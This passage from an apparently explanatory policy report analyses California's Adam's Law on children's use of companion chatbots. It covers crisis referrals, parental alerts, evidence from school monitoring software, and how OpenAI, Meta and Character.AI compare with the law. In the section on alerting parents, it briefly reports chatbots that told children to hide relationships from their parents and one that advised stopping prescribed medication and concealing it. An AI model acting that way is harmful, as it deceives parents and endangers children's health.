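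By that description, Oregon requires a connection at the first signs of suicidal thoughts, while Adam's Law reserves streamlined access for imminent threats. The difference matters only if "connect" means more than showing a number. Lines for Life's chief executive said the *JAMA* study "makes clear that connecting to 988 reduces the risk of suicide", but that claim is too strong for a study based on a comparison with projections.

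### Should the chatbot stop talking?

The best argument for a pause is that it stops a chatbot that may be making things worse, as the Raines allege ChatGPT did. AB 1988's supporters also argued that a break interrupts rumination, or returning repeatedly to the same painful thoughts, and gives people a chance to reach a human. The Koko trial offers some indirect support. If a child "just wants to chat" and the chatbot will always keep chatting, the child has little reason to try a counsellor.

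But in the same trial, most people who saw the list of crisis services did not report using one, so ending the conversation could leave many children with nobody to talk to. Some would open another chatbot with weaker safeguards, and others might learn to hide what they feel. Coppersmith and colleagues warn that people may under-report suicidal thoughts to avoid an unwanted intervention, although the evidence for this is mixed.

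A pause also does more harm than a referral when the software flags someone by mistake. About one in six of the people Koko flagged said they had been writing about someone else. If a girl asks a chatbot how to help a suicidal friend, it should not stop replying after her second message.

None of these studies tested pausing a chatbot, so the choice depends mostly on judgement. I think a company should narrow the conversation instead of ending it. The chatbot would stop role-play and open-ended discussion, give short replies that the company's clinicians had approved, and keep the text, chat and call buttons on the screen until a counsellor or another person took over. If the company could not trust its chatbot to stay within those limits, ending the conversation would be safer, but only with a quick human review.

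Adam's Law permits either approach, but its time limits could accidentally pause a chat if a child's hour-long session ends during a crisis. A company should keep the crisis buttons working after the chat closes, and should not let a message that time is up be the last thing the child sees.

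## Does alerting a parent protect the child?

An alert probably protects a child who is about to attempt suicide and whose parent is caring but unaware of the danger. It can harm a child whose parent is violent or rejecting, and other children may hide what they feel if they know a parent could be alerted. Nobody appears to have measured whether a chatbot company's alerts prevent suicide attempts. The closest evidence comes from studies of families and from software that schools use to monitor pupils' accounts.

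### What parents know and what they can do

Half of parents whose adolescent has thought about suicide don't know about those thoughts, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Parents and Teens Don't See Eye to Eye on Suicide Risk* (2019). Among parents whose child has recurrent thoughts of death, more than three-quarters are unaware of them. Black reported for the American Academy of Pediatrics that the researchers interviewed 5,137 young people aged 11 to 17 and their parents.

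Some children also deny suicidal thoughts that their parents have noticed. When a parent in the same study said a child had suicidal thoughts, the child denied it 48.4% of the time, according to Psychiatric News (2019). A company that sees only what a child types may therefore lack information a parent could supply, such as an earlier suicide attempt.

A smaller study suggests that caregivers are less likely to know about a teenager's suicidal thoughts when there is more conflict at home. O'Reilly, Dellucci and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Thoughts of Death and Suicidal Ideation Among Latinx Youth*, surveyed 120 pairs of teenagers and caregivers in one Midwestern city. Sixteen teenagers said they had thought about killing themselves in the past two weeks, but ten of their caregivers said the teenager had not. Teenagers who reported more conflict at home were much more likely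 to have suicidal thoughts that their caregiver denied, while those with supportive, attentive parents were less likely to.

The study cannot show whether conflict makes teenagers suicidal or only stops them from telling anyone, and with ten such pairs its estimates are very rough. But it suggests that parents learn the most from alerts in families that are already arguing, where it is also hardest to predict how a parent will react.

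Some chatbots have also made it harder for parents to notice a problem. According to the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, parents told the state attorneys general who wrote to AI developers in December 2025 that chatbots had instructed children to hide relationships from them. One chatbot reportedly told a child to stop taking prescribed mental health medication and explained how to hide having stopped. If a chatbot is helping a child keep a secret, a message from the company may be the parent's only warning.

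A parent who knows that a child is at risk of suicide can stay with the child, make the home safer and arrange care. Runyan, Becker and colleagues followed up parents whom hospital staff had advised on home safety (*Lethal Means Counseling for Parents of Youth Seeking Emergency Care for Suicidality*, 2016). Fewer than 10% had all the household's medicines locked up at the time of the visit, and 76% said they did afterwards. Although the study had no comparison group and relied on parents' own reports, the change is large.

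Some evidence also suggests that working with the whole family reduces suicide attempts. Asarnow, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive-Behavioral Family Treatment for Suicide Attempt Prevention*, randomly assigned 42 young people who had recently attempted suicide or harmed themselves to a family treatment or to an improved version of usual care. Three months later, nobody in the family treatment had attempted suicide, compared with an estimated third of the others. The difference is striking, but the trial was very small, and larger recent trials of treatments for young people have been disappointing.

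In both studies, a trained professional helped the parents. A parent who gets a phone alert at one in the morning has no such help, so the alert has to include instructions for what to do in the next hour.

### Children whom an alert could harm

Some parents are themselves a danger to the child. A child may have told the chatbot about a father's violence, and alerting him could provoke more of it. Other parents mean well but are ill themselves. *The impact of family-related psychosocial factors on suicidal ideation among adolescents*, a systematic review, covers six studies of parents' mental illness and suicidal behaviour, all of which linked these to suicidal thoughts in the child. An alert may therefore reach a parent who is also in crisis.

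An alert can also reveal a child's sexuality or gender identity. In Vancouver, Washington, school monitoring software flagged the online diary of a gay teenager who wrote about struggling with homophobic parents, according to AP News' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* (2025). That alert went to school staff, who could withhold the reason from his parents. If he had written the same words to a chatbot and then threatened suicide, the company would have alerted his parents.

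A discreet message only partly solves this problem. A company can tell a parent that a child may be in immediate danger without saying why, but the parent will ask, and may take the phone and read the conversation. The parent can also request the conversations under California's privacy law, and the company will still have them because it must preserve them after notifying a parent.

Surveys of pupils suggest that unwanted disclosure is a problem with monitoring. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022), 29% of LGBTQ pupils said that monitoring at school had outed them or someone they knew. This figure shows how widely pupils hear about such cases rather than the share who were outed, since several pupils may have had the same case in mind.

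### Would children stop confiding?

The best evidence on confidentiality comes from medicine. In *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care*, Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) played recordings of a doctor's appointment to 562 Californian high school pupils. Each pupil heard one of three versions, chosen at random:

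| What the doctor said about confidentiality | Pupils willing to return to the doctor |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% |
| Confidential, with exceptions | 62% |
| Confidential, without exceptions | 72% |

Any promise of confidentiality also raised the share willing to talk about sex, drugs and mental health, from 39% to about 47%.

These were imagined visits to a doctor almost thirty years ago, so the exact figures do not transfer to chatbots, but the order of the results is still useful. Exceptions put some pupils off, but a promise with exceptions did better than no promise at all. A company that may alert a parent can honestly promise privacy only with a clear and narrow exception.

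*The Impact of COVID on Adolescent Mental Health, Self-Harm and Suicide*, a position paper of the European Academy of Pediatrics, similarly advises doctors to make sure a suicidal adolescent knows that confidentiality ends when there is an immediate threat to life. If the adolescent has suicidal thoughts but no plan, the paper says it is usually safe to follow the case for a few days while exploring the family's situation.

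The broadly worded warning that Adam's Law requires is less reassuring than one that says when a company will contact parents. A company is free to add that it does so only when it believes a life is in immediate danger, if that is true. This would take one sentence and might keep some children talking.

Monitoring seems to make pupils guarded. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Student Activity Monitoring Software* (2021), 58% of pupils at monitored schools said monitoring kept them from sharing their true thoughts or ideas online, and 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for. This caution is dangerous for a suicidal child, because a chatbot cannot show a crisis line in response to something the child never writes.

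If the possibility of a parental alert stops a child from confiding in a chatbot, the effect depends on what the child does instead. A child who tells a friend or an aunt may be better off, but one who moves to an app with no safeguards or tells nobody is not.

### What happened when schools tried it

Schools have the longest experience of using software to find suicidal children. Programs such as Gaggle, GoGuardian and Bark scan what pupils write and search for on school accounts and devices, and alert staff to signs of self-harm or violence. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (2025), a study of 14 companies that sell such monitoring, cites a survey in which nine out of ten secondary school teachers said their schools monitored pupils online. Most parents, teachers and administrators support monitoring pupils for these risks, while pupils' views are mixed.

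Of 14 school surveillance companies, 12 monitor pupils around the clock, 10 use AI to flag activity, and only 6 use teams of human reviewers, based on the percentages in UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7*.

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with school staff, health care providers, parents and others. According to K-12 Dive, some interviewees described pupils at imminent risk of suicide whom the school's other programmes would have missed. These individual cases are the best evidence that alerts help, but they do not show how often such cases occur.

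In an essay for Time, the RAND researchers wrote that no study had followed flagged pupils to see which were truly at risk, or counted the at-risk pupils the software missed. They added that nobody had systematically recorded what happened after an alert. A later Associated Press investigation, published in Newsday, found no independent study showing that monitoring lowers suicide rates.

A few districts' figures have become public. They measure different things, so they cannot be combined into one error rate.

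*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle's software flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. One pupil triggered an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Officials also said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Even if all of those fell within the same ten months, they would be a small share of the alerts. A district might reasonably accept so many false alarms to catch those threats, because a counsellor can dismiss a flagged essay in a minute.

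The school safety programme in Polk County, Florida, a district with more than 100,000 pupils, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under a state law that permits compulsory mental health examinations. Many of the alerts may have been serious, or officials may have used the strongest response too readily. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember such examinations as traumatic.

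Vancouver had far more alerts for its size. AP News found that they concerned nearly 2,200 pupils in one school year, about 10% of the district. The software clearly flagged much more than imminent danger. One pupil had asked a search engine why her boyfriend hit her, which is a good reason for a counsellor to talk to her but doesn't show whether she was suicidal.

Much of the harm in these accounts came from the people who received the alerts. A teacher told the RAND researchers about a pupil who was suspended during a mental health crisis instead of seeing a counsellor. Many schools sent suicide alerts straight to the police at weekends and in the holidays, when no staff were available to read them. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the RAND researchers, told the Associated Press that more alerts would not improve suicide prevention in schools without enough counsellors. Nor would they help a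 family that has to wait three months to see a therapist.

Lawrence's experience also shows how hard it is for an institution to give up alerts once it has them. The new system "inundated" the district, which the superintendent blamed on a lack of training, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. Current and former students sued in 2025, alleging unconstitutional surveillance. The district asked the court to dismiss the case partly because it had stopped using Gaggle, but it had already replaced Gaggle with a similar product, Smith reported in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*.

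### How a chatbot company differs from a school

A school can find the child because it has the pupil's name, address and timetable, and on a weekday a counsellor can be with the child within minutes. Staff may have met the parents, and California law requires teachers to report suspected child abuse. A chatbot company may have only an email address and the conversation, and Adam's Law does not require it to report abuse.

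School staff also see the software's alerts before the family does, so they can dismiss a false alarm, speak to the pupil alone and decide whether to call home. A chatbot company's alert goes directly to the parent, so a mistake that would embarrass a pupil in a counsellor's office may cause serious distress at home. The company's reviewers, who have never met the child, can do some of the counsellor's work.

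School software often sees only fragments, such as a search or a line in an essay. A chatbot company has the whole exchange and can ask the child what they meant, so it should less often mistake homework for a sign of crisis. But the conversations are also far more intimate than most of what a pupil writes on a school laptop, so telling a parent about them can do more damage.

School monitoring and Adam's Law also reach different families. School monitoring covers nearly every pupil, and families that refuse it often have to supply their own computer. Under Adam's Law, alerts about imminent threats go only to parents whose accounts are linked to their child's. Some of the most hostile parents will never link an account, but a controlling parent may insist on it.

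### Apple's withdrawn alerts

In August 2021 Apple announced a similar parental alert for younger children in its Messages app, which would detect sexually explicit images on children's accounts. If a parent had turned the alert on, the app would warn a child under 13 before they viewed or sent such an image, and tell them that it would notify the parent if they went ahead.

The Center for Democracy and Technology organised a letter in which more than 90 civil society organisations asked Apple to abandon its plan to alert parents, along with a separate plan to scan photos for child abuse material. They warned that the alerts could endanger children with abusive parents and LGBTQ children with unsympathetic parents. Apple released the feature that December without the parental alerts. The child still saw a warning and could choose to message a trusted adult.

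The Apple precedent is weaker than it looks, because an explicit picture is seldom a matter of life and death. Telling a parent about one a week late usually does little harm, but a week's delay after a suicide threat may be too long to save the child. Still, critics thought Apple's plan unsafe even though it included an advance warning, an age limit and an opt-in for parents. None of those features protects a child whose parent has opted in and is dangerous.

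### What privacy, civil liberties and LGBTQ groups have said

Similar groups have long criticised school monitoring. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, cites cases where monitoring revealed private details about pupils' sexuality. The Future of Privacy Forum warned in a report, described by Education Week (2021), that gay, bisexual and transgender pupils could face harassment because of what the software flags. It added that poorer pupils are monitored more closely because they rely on school computers. In 2022 the Trevor Project, which runs a crisis line for LGBTQ young people, returned a $25,000 donation from Gaggle after criticism of the company's effect on those pupils.

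The Assembly committee's July lists of supporters and opponents of SB 1119 do not include the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation or any LGBTQ organisation. These groups might have been expected to fight this bill too, because in June 2026 its rule on notifying parents was still much broader than the enacted one and made no exception for dangerous homes. Oakland Privacy, the most prominent privacy group that took a position, made no recorded request about parental notice.

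When legislators added the safety exception on 28 August, they were not answering an objection that the committee had recorded. Groups absent from the list did not necessarily approve, since some may have been concentrating on the age checks or on the dozens of other technology bills before the Legislature.

### Bills that would make notice compulsory

Several bills would have gone further than Adam's Law. AB 2023, the Assembly's parallel bill, had the same 12-hour rule as SB 1119 in its June version, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023* (2026). In Congress, Senator Jon Husted's CHAT Act would require companies to link every minor's companion chatbot account to a parent's and to tell the parent immediately about any interaction involving suicidal ideation.

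| Law or bill | When a company must tell a parent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law, before harm occurs | Credible and imminent threat, unless the company connects the child to a crisis line | Signed; duty starts 1 July 2027 |
| AB 2023, June 2026 version | Substantial risk of harm, within 12 hours, if accounts are linked | Its authors joined SB 1119 |
| AB 1988 | Never; a company's policy may include notifying "appropriate contacts" | Stalled in the Senate |
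| CHAT Act (federal) | Any interaction involving suicidal ideation, immediately | Introduced September 2025; Congress does not appear to have enacted it |
| New York's AI companion law | Never; the company must refer the user to a crisis service | In force since November 2025 |

The CHAT Act has the broadest trigger. It would alert the many parents who do not know about their child's suicidal thoughts, which is the strongest argument for alerts. It would also alert violent parents, because the bill as introduced makes no exception for them. Children would quickly learn that any mention of suicide is reported to their parents, so a child who wants to ask whether suicidal thoughts are normal would have good reason not to ask a chatbot.

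New York's approach avoids those dangers by leaving parents out, but the child then loses the help they could give. Adam's Law lets each company choose between the two approaches when a threat is imminent.

### Do the safeguards in Adam's Law work?

The high threshold is the most effective protection against needless disclosure, because it limits alerts to the cases in which a parent's help matters most. But it also means that most parents who don't know about their child's suicide risk won't be alerted. When O'Reilly and colleagues surveyed their 120 families, the answers raised a possible suicide risk for 21 teenagers. The researchers judged that none of them were in imminent danger, but still contacted their caregivers and offered them resources. Under Adam's Law, a chatbot company that made the same judgement would not have to contact any of their parents.

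Within 24 hours, the researchers contacted teenagers who had reported suicidal thoughts to assess the risk further, an advantage over an automatic alert. A company could do something similar for children who are not in immediate danger. For instance, its chatbot could suggest telling a parent and offer to help plan what to say. The child would control which details to share, and the parent would still find out.

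The exception for dangerous homes depends on what the child has typed, and many abused children never mention the abuse. A company should therefore not record a home as safe just because the conversation doesn't mention violence.

The simplest remedy is to ask the child. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that partly does this. When its software detects a risk, the chatbot asks the pupil whether it has understood correctly, and then what is happening. One possible answer is that the pupil is worried about someone hurting them. If the pupil confirms a severe problem, the chatbot gives a crisis line, works through a safety plan and alerts school staff. If the pupil answers no, a clinician reviews the chat within 24 hours.

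During a crisis, a companion chatbot could also ask the child whether contacting a parent would be dangerous. The company should ask before a crisis too, since a child in acute distress may not answer. It shouldn't ask only when the accounts are linked, because the parent may be holding the phone. It would be better to ask a few days later, in a private part of the settings, and let the child change the answer at any time. The company would also have to keep the answer off any page the parent can see.

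Some children will falsely say that a parent is dangerous to stop the alert, so a company has to decide how much weight to give the claim. If a child says "My dad hits me", the company should not notify him, even without proof, because it can't check the claim in time. But if a child is about to die, "My mum will be furious" is not a good enough reason to withhold the alert. A child who expects to be thrown out for being gay is closer to the first case, since losing one's home at 15 is surely a serious harm.

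A child could die because a company alerted an abusive parent, who responded with violence, or because it failed to alert a safe one and left the child with only a crisis line. If the threat is imminent and the child hasn't indicated whether the parent is safe, telling the parent seems less risky, since most parents will try to keep their child alive. A human reviewer should still check for signs of abuse first if that takes minutes rather than hours.

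The helpline alternative suits a child in a dangerous home because it offers help without alerting anyone at home. But it is a poor substitute for a good parent, who can stay with the child all night.

The law neither requires nor forbids a third option, which is to let a child name another adult in advance, such as a grandparent or an older sister, for the company to contact if the parents are not safe. *The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm* (2026) argues that safety depends on trusted caregivers, clinicians, schools and crisis services as well as on the software. A grandmother who lives nearby could reach the child quickly, but if she is not the child's guardian, contacting her would not count as notice to a parent under Adam's Law, and the company would still have to provide the crisis line.

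## What do chatbot companies offer now, and what must they change by July 2027?

OpenAI and Meta already alert parents to serious signs of self-harm in a teenager's chats, although Adam's Law would let them offer a crisis line instead. They have more to change to meet the law's default limits. Neither company describes a one-hour session limit or a two-hour daily chat limit, and OpenAI leaves ChatGPT's memory on by default for teenagers. Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI versions of fictional characters, has less to change because it has barred under-18s from open-ended chat since November 2025.

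### ChatGPT

OpenAI puts users in a separate version of its chatbot, ChatGPT for Teens, if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes break reminders, regular cues that ChatGPT is an AI, and rules against using romantic language or encouraging emotional dependence. Teenagers get these protections whether or not a parent is involved.

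To use ChatGPT's parental controls, a parent and teenager must link their accounts. Either can send an invitation by email or phone number, and the other must accept it, according to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. A teenager can link to only one parent at a time. The parent can turn off features such as memory, voice and image generation, and can set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. The teenager can see these settings but cannot change them, so OpenAI has no changes by the teenager to report.

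However, the teenager can end the link at any time. OpenAI then notifies the parent, which Adam's Law does not require, but the parent loses the safety alerts and control of the settings. Unlinking also removes at least one restriction, a parent's block on Health (a feature that can connect to a teenager's health data).

From July 2027, OpenAI should also make sure that unlinking restores the law's defaults for memory and any other parent-only settings that a parent had loosened.

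OpenAI alerts a linked parent when its trained reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern. It also sends alerts about possible eating disorders and about accounts it permanently closes over a teenager's conversations about violence. An alert briefly describes the type of concern and may suggest where to find support, but it includes none of the conversation. OpenAI's support staff will not supply a transcript, though a parent may still be able to get one under California's privacy law.

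The alerts are on by default but may not work for the first few hours after the accounts are linked, so a parent who links accounts because a child seems desperate cannot rely on an alert that evening.

### Meta AI

Meta offers its assistant, Meta AI, inside Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. Parents use a feature called supervision, which starts only when the teenager requests it or accepts an invitation. Each teenager can have one supervising parent. Teenagers can stop supervision themselves, but Meta tells the parent immediately, according to its *Support your teen with supervision*.

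In 2024, Instagram also gave teenagers who removed supervision 24 hours to change their minds, and kept the parent's settings in place during that time. A chatbot company could copy this to give parents a day to talk to their child before the controls disappear.

A supervising parent can move Meta AI from its standard teenage setting to a stricter one, in which it declines more requests. Meta tells the teenager about the change, and the teenager needs the parent's approval to reverse it. Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, explained in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) that parents can also limit time on the whole app to as little as 15 minutes a day.

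Instagram has offered something close to the notice that legislators deleted from SB 1119. In 2024, it notified supervising parents if a teenager changed certain settings, such as account privacy or who could send messages. These settings were for social media, not chatbots, but a large company evidently found such notices practical.

Parents can see the broad topics their teenager has raised with Meta AI in the past seven days, but not the messages. The list can mislead. When a teenager asks about one sub-topic, Meta shows the parent the main topic and every possible sub-topic, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. A question about a friend's quarrel with his siblings would appear under "Relationships", a heading that also covers couples and self-identity. A parent who is hostile to gay people could easily conclude that their child is gay,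 whether or not that is true. The teenager can see the same list, so they can at least anticipate the parent's questions.

Meta added crisis alerts in July 2026. Software looks for chats that suggest a teenager may be at risk, including those with a subtle but clear reference to self-harm. A person reviews each flagged chat before Meta contacts the parent. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta sends the alert anyway, according to its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026). The parent also gets expert advice on how to talk to the child. The alerts went first to parents who use Instagram supervision in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada.

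This threshold is much lower than a "credible and imminent threat" and closer to the one in the 17 August draft. Meta will therefore alert many parents who would not be told under the enacted law, but it will also send more false alarms and expose more children to a bad reaction at home.

Neither Meta's announcement nor OpenAI's help page mentions a check for whether an alert would put the child in danger, though both companies may make one privately. They will need one by July 2027 if they want to use alerts to comply with the clause on imminent threats, because that clause has a safety exception. Allowing only one linked parent makes this harder, because if that parent is violent, the company has no safer parent on the service to tell.

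Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when a user of any age appears to be at imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in 2025. Adam's Law doesn't require companies to contact emergency services, though doing so could help a child whose parent is asleep or has no linked account.

### Character.AI and other services that bar children

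In October 2025, Character.AI decided to end open-ended chat for under-18s (Fortune, 2025). The ban took effect on 25 November, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Teenagers can still use the app to make videos, stories and streams with its characters.

Character.AI still offers Parental Insights, a weekly email about a teenager's activity that it launched in March 2025. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) noted that parents had by then sued the company at least twice, alleging that it was responsible for their children's self-harm and suicide. The email shows how much time the teenager spends on the app and which characters they use most, but doesn't include conversations. The teenager starts the reports by entering a parent's email address and can add more than one parent, according to the company's safety page, as quoted by the archive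 ConductAtlas. *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (Waters, 2025) reported that a teenager needs a parent's confirmation to withdraw that parent's access. This is stricter than OpenAI's and Meta's rules on unlinking.

Parental Insights, Character.AI's weekly email to parents, would not be enough if the company let children chat again. Parents don't need an account to receive it, so it does not create a linked account, and it gives them no way to adjust the law's default settings. It could also arrive days after a suicide threat.

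While the ban lasts, the company needs only an age check and a published description of that check for any companion chatbot closed to children. But if one of the remaining features, such as a "story", lets a child write to a character that answers in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship over many visits, it may still count as a companion chatbot. The full set of duties would then apply to it.

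Anthropic also restricts its own chatbot service, claude.ai, to adults. Meta lets teenagers use its assistant but not its AI characters. It announced in January 2026 that it was pausing teenagers' access to the characters while it built a new version, and its help page still listed the restriction in mid-2026. It has promised that parents will be able to block individual characters or turn off one-on-one chats with all of them. If Meta brings the characters back for teenagers after July 2027, it will have to assess the risks to children first. Time spent with the characters will count towards the same two hours a day as time with the assistant.

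### How ChatGPT and Meta AI compare with the law

The table compares the main requirements with what OpenAI and Meta had published by late 2026. "Not stated" means the companies' descriptions of their controls do not cover the point.

| Requirement from 1 July 2027 | ChatGPT | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| Parental alert or direct helpline access when a threat is imminent | Complies: offers alerts and helplines | Probably complies: alerts parents and directs teenagers to helplines |
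| Telling the child that a parent is being alerted | Not stated | Not stated |
| Memory off by default | Must change: usually on | Not stated |
| Push notifications off by default | Not stated | Must change: sleep mode silences them only at night |
| One-hour limit on a session | Must add: has break reminders | Must add |
| Two-hour daily limit on chatting | Must add: has optional quiet hours | Must change: reminds teenagers to leave Instagram after 60 minutes a day |
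| Linked parent can adjust all four defaults | Must add controls for time and notifications | Must add controls specific to the chatbot |
| Parent can block a child under 16 | Not stated, though quiet hours block access at set times | Must add: no switch described for the assistant |

Helplines matter most for children without linked accounts, because parental alerts cannot help them. OpenAI describes helplines that teenagers can reach by phone, text or chat. Meta says only that its assistant "directs" teenagers to helplines. If the assistant just displays a phone number, Meta may not be providing the "streamlined access" that the law requires.

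Telling the child about an alert should be easy to add. ChatGPT already warns adults before it notifies their chosen trusted contact. OpenAI and Meta could give linked children the law's advance warning in the invitation they accept.

Time limits will take more work. ChatGPT's quiet hours let a parent block it from 10 p.m., for example, but not cap a teenager's use at two hours a day. Meta can already block a teenager from Instagram when a daily limit runs out, but the law's limit applies to time spent "chatting" with chatbots, so Meta will have to separate that time from scrolling and add it up across Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. The law does not specify how to count the time when a teenager asks Meta AI one question, watches videos for ten minutes and then asks another. Counting the whole ten minutes would be unfair to the teenager, but counting only the seconds spent typing would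 make the limit almost meaningless.

The rule on push notifications raises a similar problem for apps that include a chatbot. It requires companies to "disable push notifications" without specifying which ones. Read literally, it might silence every Instagram notification for a teenager who can use Meta AI, including those about messages from friends. A court would probably limit the rule to notifications from or about the chatbot, since the rest of the section regulates chatbots. Meta could then keep sending teenagers ordinary Instagram notifications, but not ones inviting them back to a conversation with Meta AI.

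Besides changing the four parent-only settings, OpenAI will probably also have to stop training on linked teenagers' conversations or remove personal information from them first. By default, it may now use these conversations to improve its models, though the parent can turn this off. From July 2027, section 21813 allows a company to use a child's personal information only as necessary to provide or maintain a service the child requested, protect safety or security, or meet legal needs. One child's chats are hardly necessary to maintain ChatGPT, though OpenAI could argue that training counts as maintenance. A parent's consent might not solve the problem, because the section makes no exception for it.

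OpenAI and Meta may also have to change how they delete accounts. Under the law's record-keeping rules, a teenager who asks for deletion after an alert about an imminent threat will have to wait at least three years.

### Three choices for a company

A company has to decide whether to let children use its chatbot, how to identify them, and what to do when a child is about to self-harm. Most of the costs come from letting children use it.

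Excluding children costs a small company little, because it avoids the risk assessments, the parental controls and the crisis protocol for children, though SB 243 still requires a protocol for users of every age. But a child who gets past the age check gets the adult service, without time limits or parental alerts. The costs of Adam's Law may also lead some companies to impose the kind of ban on minors that Newsom wanted to avoid when he vetoed AB 1064. Such a ban would be reasonable for an app that sells virtual romance, but children would lose useful help if an app that teaches algebra excluded them.

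OpenAI has more reason to admit teenagers. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) wrote that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. The same teenagers may also ask about a break-up, so the figure doesn't show what share of their conversations are about schoolwork. But it suggests that a complete ban would take away something many of them find useful.

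A company that admits children can either check users' ages or protect every user as a child. OpenAI and Meta already sort users by age, and both use software to estimate a user's age when the stated age may be false. The law instead starts with the age signal from the user's device. The software is still worth keeping because it may catch a child whose phone reports a false adult birth date. The law does not clearly require this second check, but a company that admits children must publish how it identifies users who are "likely" to be children.

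Age-estimation software also places some adults in the teenage version. OpenAI lets them prove their age, though their accounts can take up to an hour to update. These adults may hardly notice the difference now, but from July 2027 they would also face the two-hour limit and be unable to change it, so many more people will probably ask OpenAI for an age check.

The last choice is whether to alert a parent, connect the child to 988, or do both. OpenAI and Meta already do both, at least where accounts are linked, and have paid for the reviewers that alerts require. Dropping the alerts would save them some money but would look terrible once a child died. A small company with no reviewers is more likely to offer only the crisis line. Parents may therefore get alerts from the biggest services but none from a little-known companion app, where a lonely child may be in more danger.

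### Why OpenAI supported the bill

OpenAI endorsed SB 1119 on 31 August 2026, shortly before the Legislature passed it. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (2026), Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president for global policy, argued that California could set a strong standard in the absence of federal action, and that the bill protected teenagers without taking away tools they use to learn. She also approved of how the bill treats AI as different from social media, where the main concern has been addictive feeds.

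O'Leary's list of requirements that OpenAI strongly supported included determining users' ages, assessing risks before release, undergoing independent audits, giving parents tools, limiting targeted advertising and connecting young people with crisis support. It did not include notifying parents, though she mentioned elsewhere that OpenAI already does this in high-risk situations. The omission fits the enacted text, which had made parental notice optional three days earlier.

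In her most detailed argument, she wrote that memory of earlier conversations helps ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently, recognise worrying patterns and support longer projects. The safety part of this argument has little bearing on the default setting, because the law lets a company use earlier conversations to keep a child safe even when memory is off. The learning part is stronger, because without memory a student who spends three weeks on a chemistry project would waste time explaining it again every day.

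OpenAI gets only part of what it wants from the enacted text. In its letter to Newsom, it called memory "integral" to the version for 13- to 17-year-olds and praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses" of it. But the looser memory rules start at 16. For 13- to 15-year-olds, OpenAI will have to turn memory off unless a linked parent turns it on. For 16- and 17-year-olds, it may try to keep memory on by showing that its safety controls work over long periods, but this is risky because the clause is badly drafted.

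The letter is dated 28 August, the day legislators added those looser rules. Its praise fits the new wording much better than the draft of 17 August, so OpenAI seems to have known about the changes in advance. Gizmodo reported that Altman had tried to lobby Newsom before the bill passed, and cited Politico's report that the late amendments also narrowed when families could sue. It is unclear whether Altman influenced any of the changes. OpenAI would not comment on the record about his approach to Newsom, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two men had spoken directly that week.

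Self-interest can explain OpenAI's endorsement without a secret bargain. The company had launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August with many of the features the bill would require, so complying will cost it less than it will cost a competitor that has built nothing. But OpenAI also accepted audits and limits it had not adopted on its own. O'Leary added that "continued study and collaboration" could improve key provisions, which suggests the company will ask for changes.

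### How many families link their accounts

Companies have published little about how many families use these controls. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) reported in April that the number of US teenagers in supervision had more than doubled in a year, but gave no total. That increase also includes supervision of Meta's social media apps, so it does not show how many parents are concerned about the chatbot. OpenAI's announcements of its parental controls and of ChatGPT for Teens include no figure for linked accounts.

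To link accounts, a parent has to know that the feature exists, open an account and send an invitation, and the teenager has to accept. A teenager who values privacy can ignore the invitation. The families who link accounts are probably not typical, and parents who already talk to their children about AI are likely to be overrepresented.

If few children's accounts are linked to a parent's, parental alerts will miss most children at risk. Suppose a million children use a chatbot, 150 of them are about to attempt suicide or harm themselves in a given week, and 10% of accounts are linked. If linked children are as likely to be at risk as others, the company could alert the parents of only 15 of the 150, even if its software detected every case. The other 135 would depend on the crisis line. The number of useful alerts could be even lower, because children in conflict with their parents may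 be both more likely to be suicidal and less likely to accept a link.

The default limits depend much less on attentive parents than the alerts do. They cover all million children from the start, and an exception requires a linked account. If nobody links an account, every child the company has identified keeps the two-hour limit, and no child gets notifications.

The limits may also lead more teenagers to link their accounts with a parent's. Today a 15-year-old ChatGPT user who accepts a parent's invitation gains little beyond the chance that the parent will get help in a crisis, and may lose voice mode or late-night access. From July 2027, only a linked parent will be able to give that teenager more time or turn on memory. Many teenagers will then have a reason to invite their parents, and companies will have a commercial reason to make linking easy. Parents who link this way will also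 start receiving alerts if the company sends them.

### How children get round the controls

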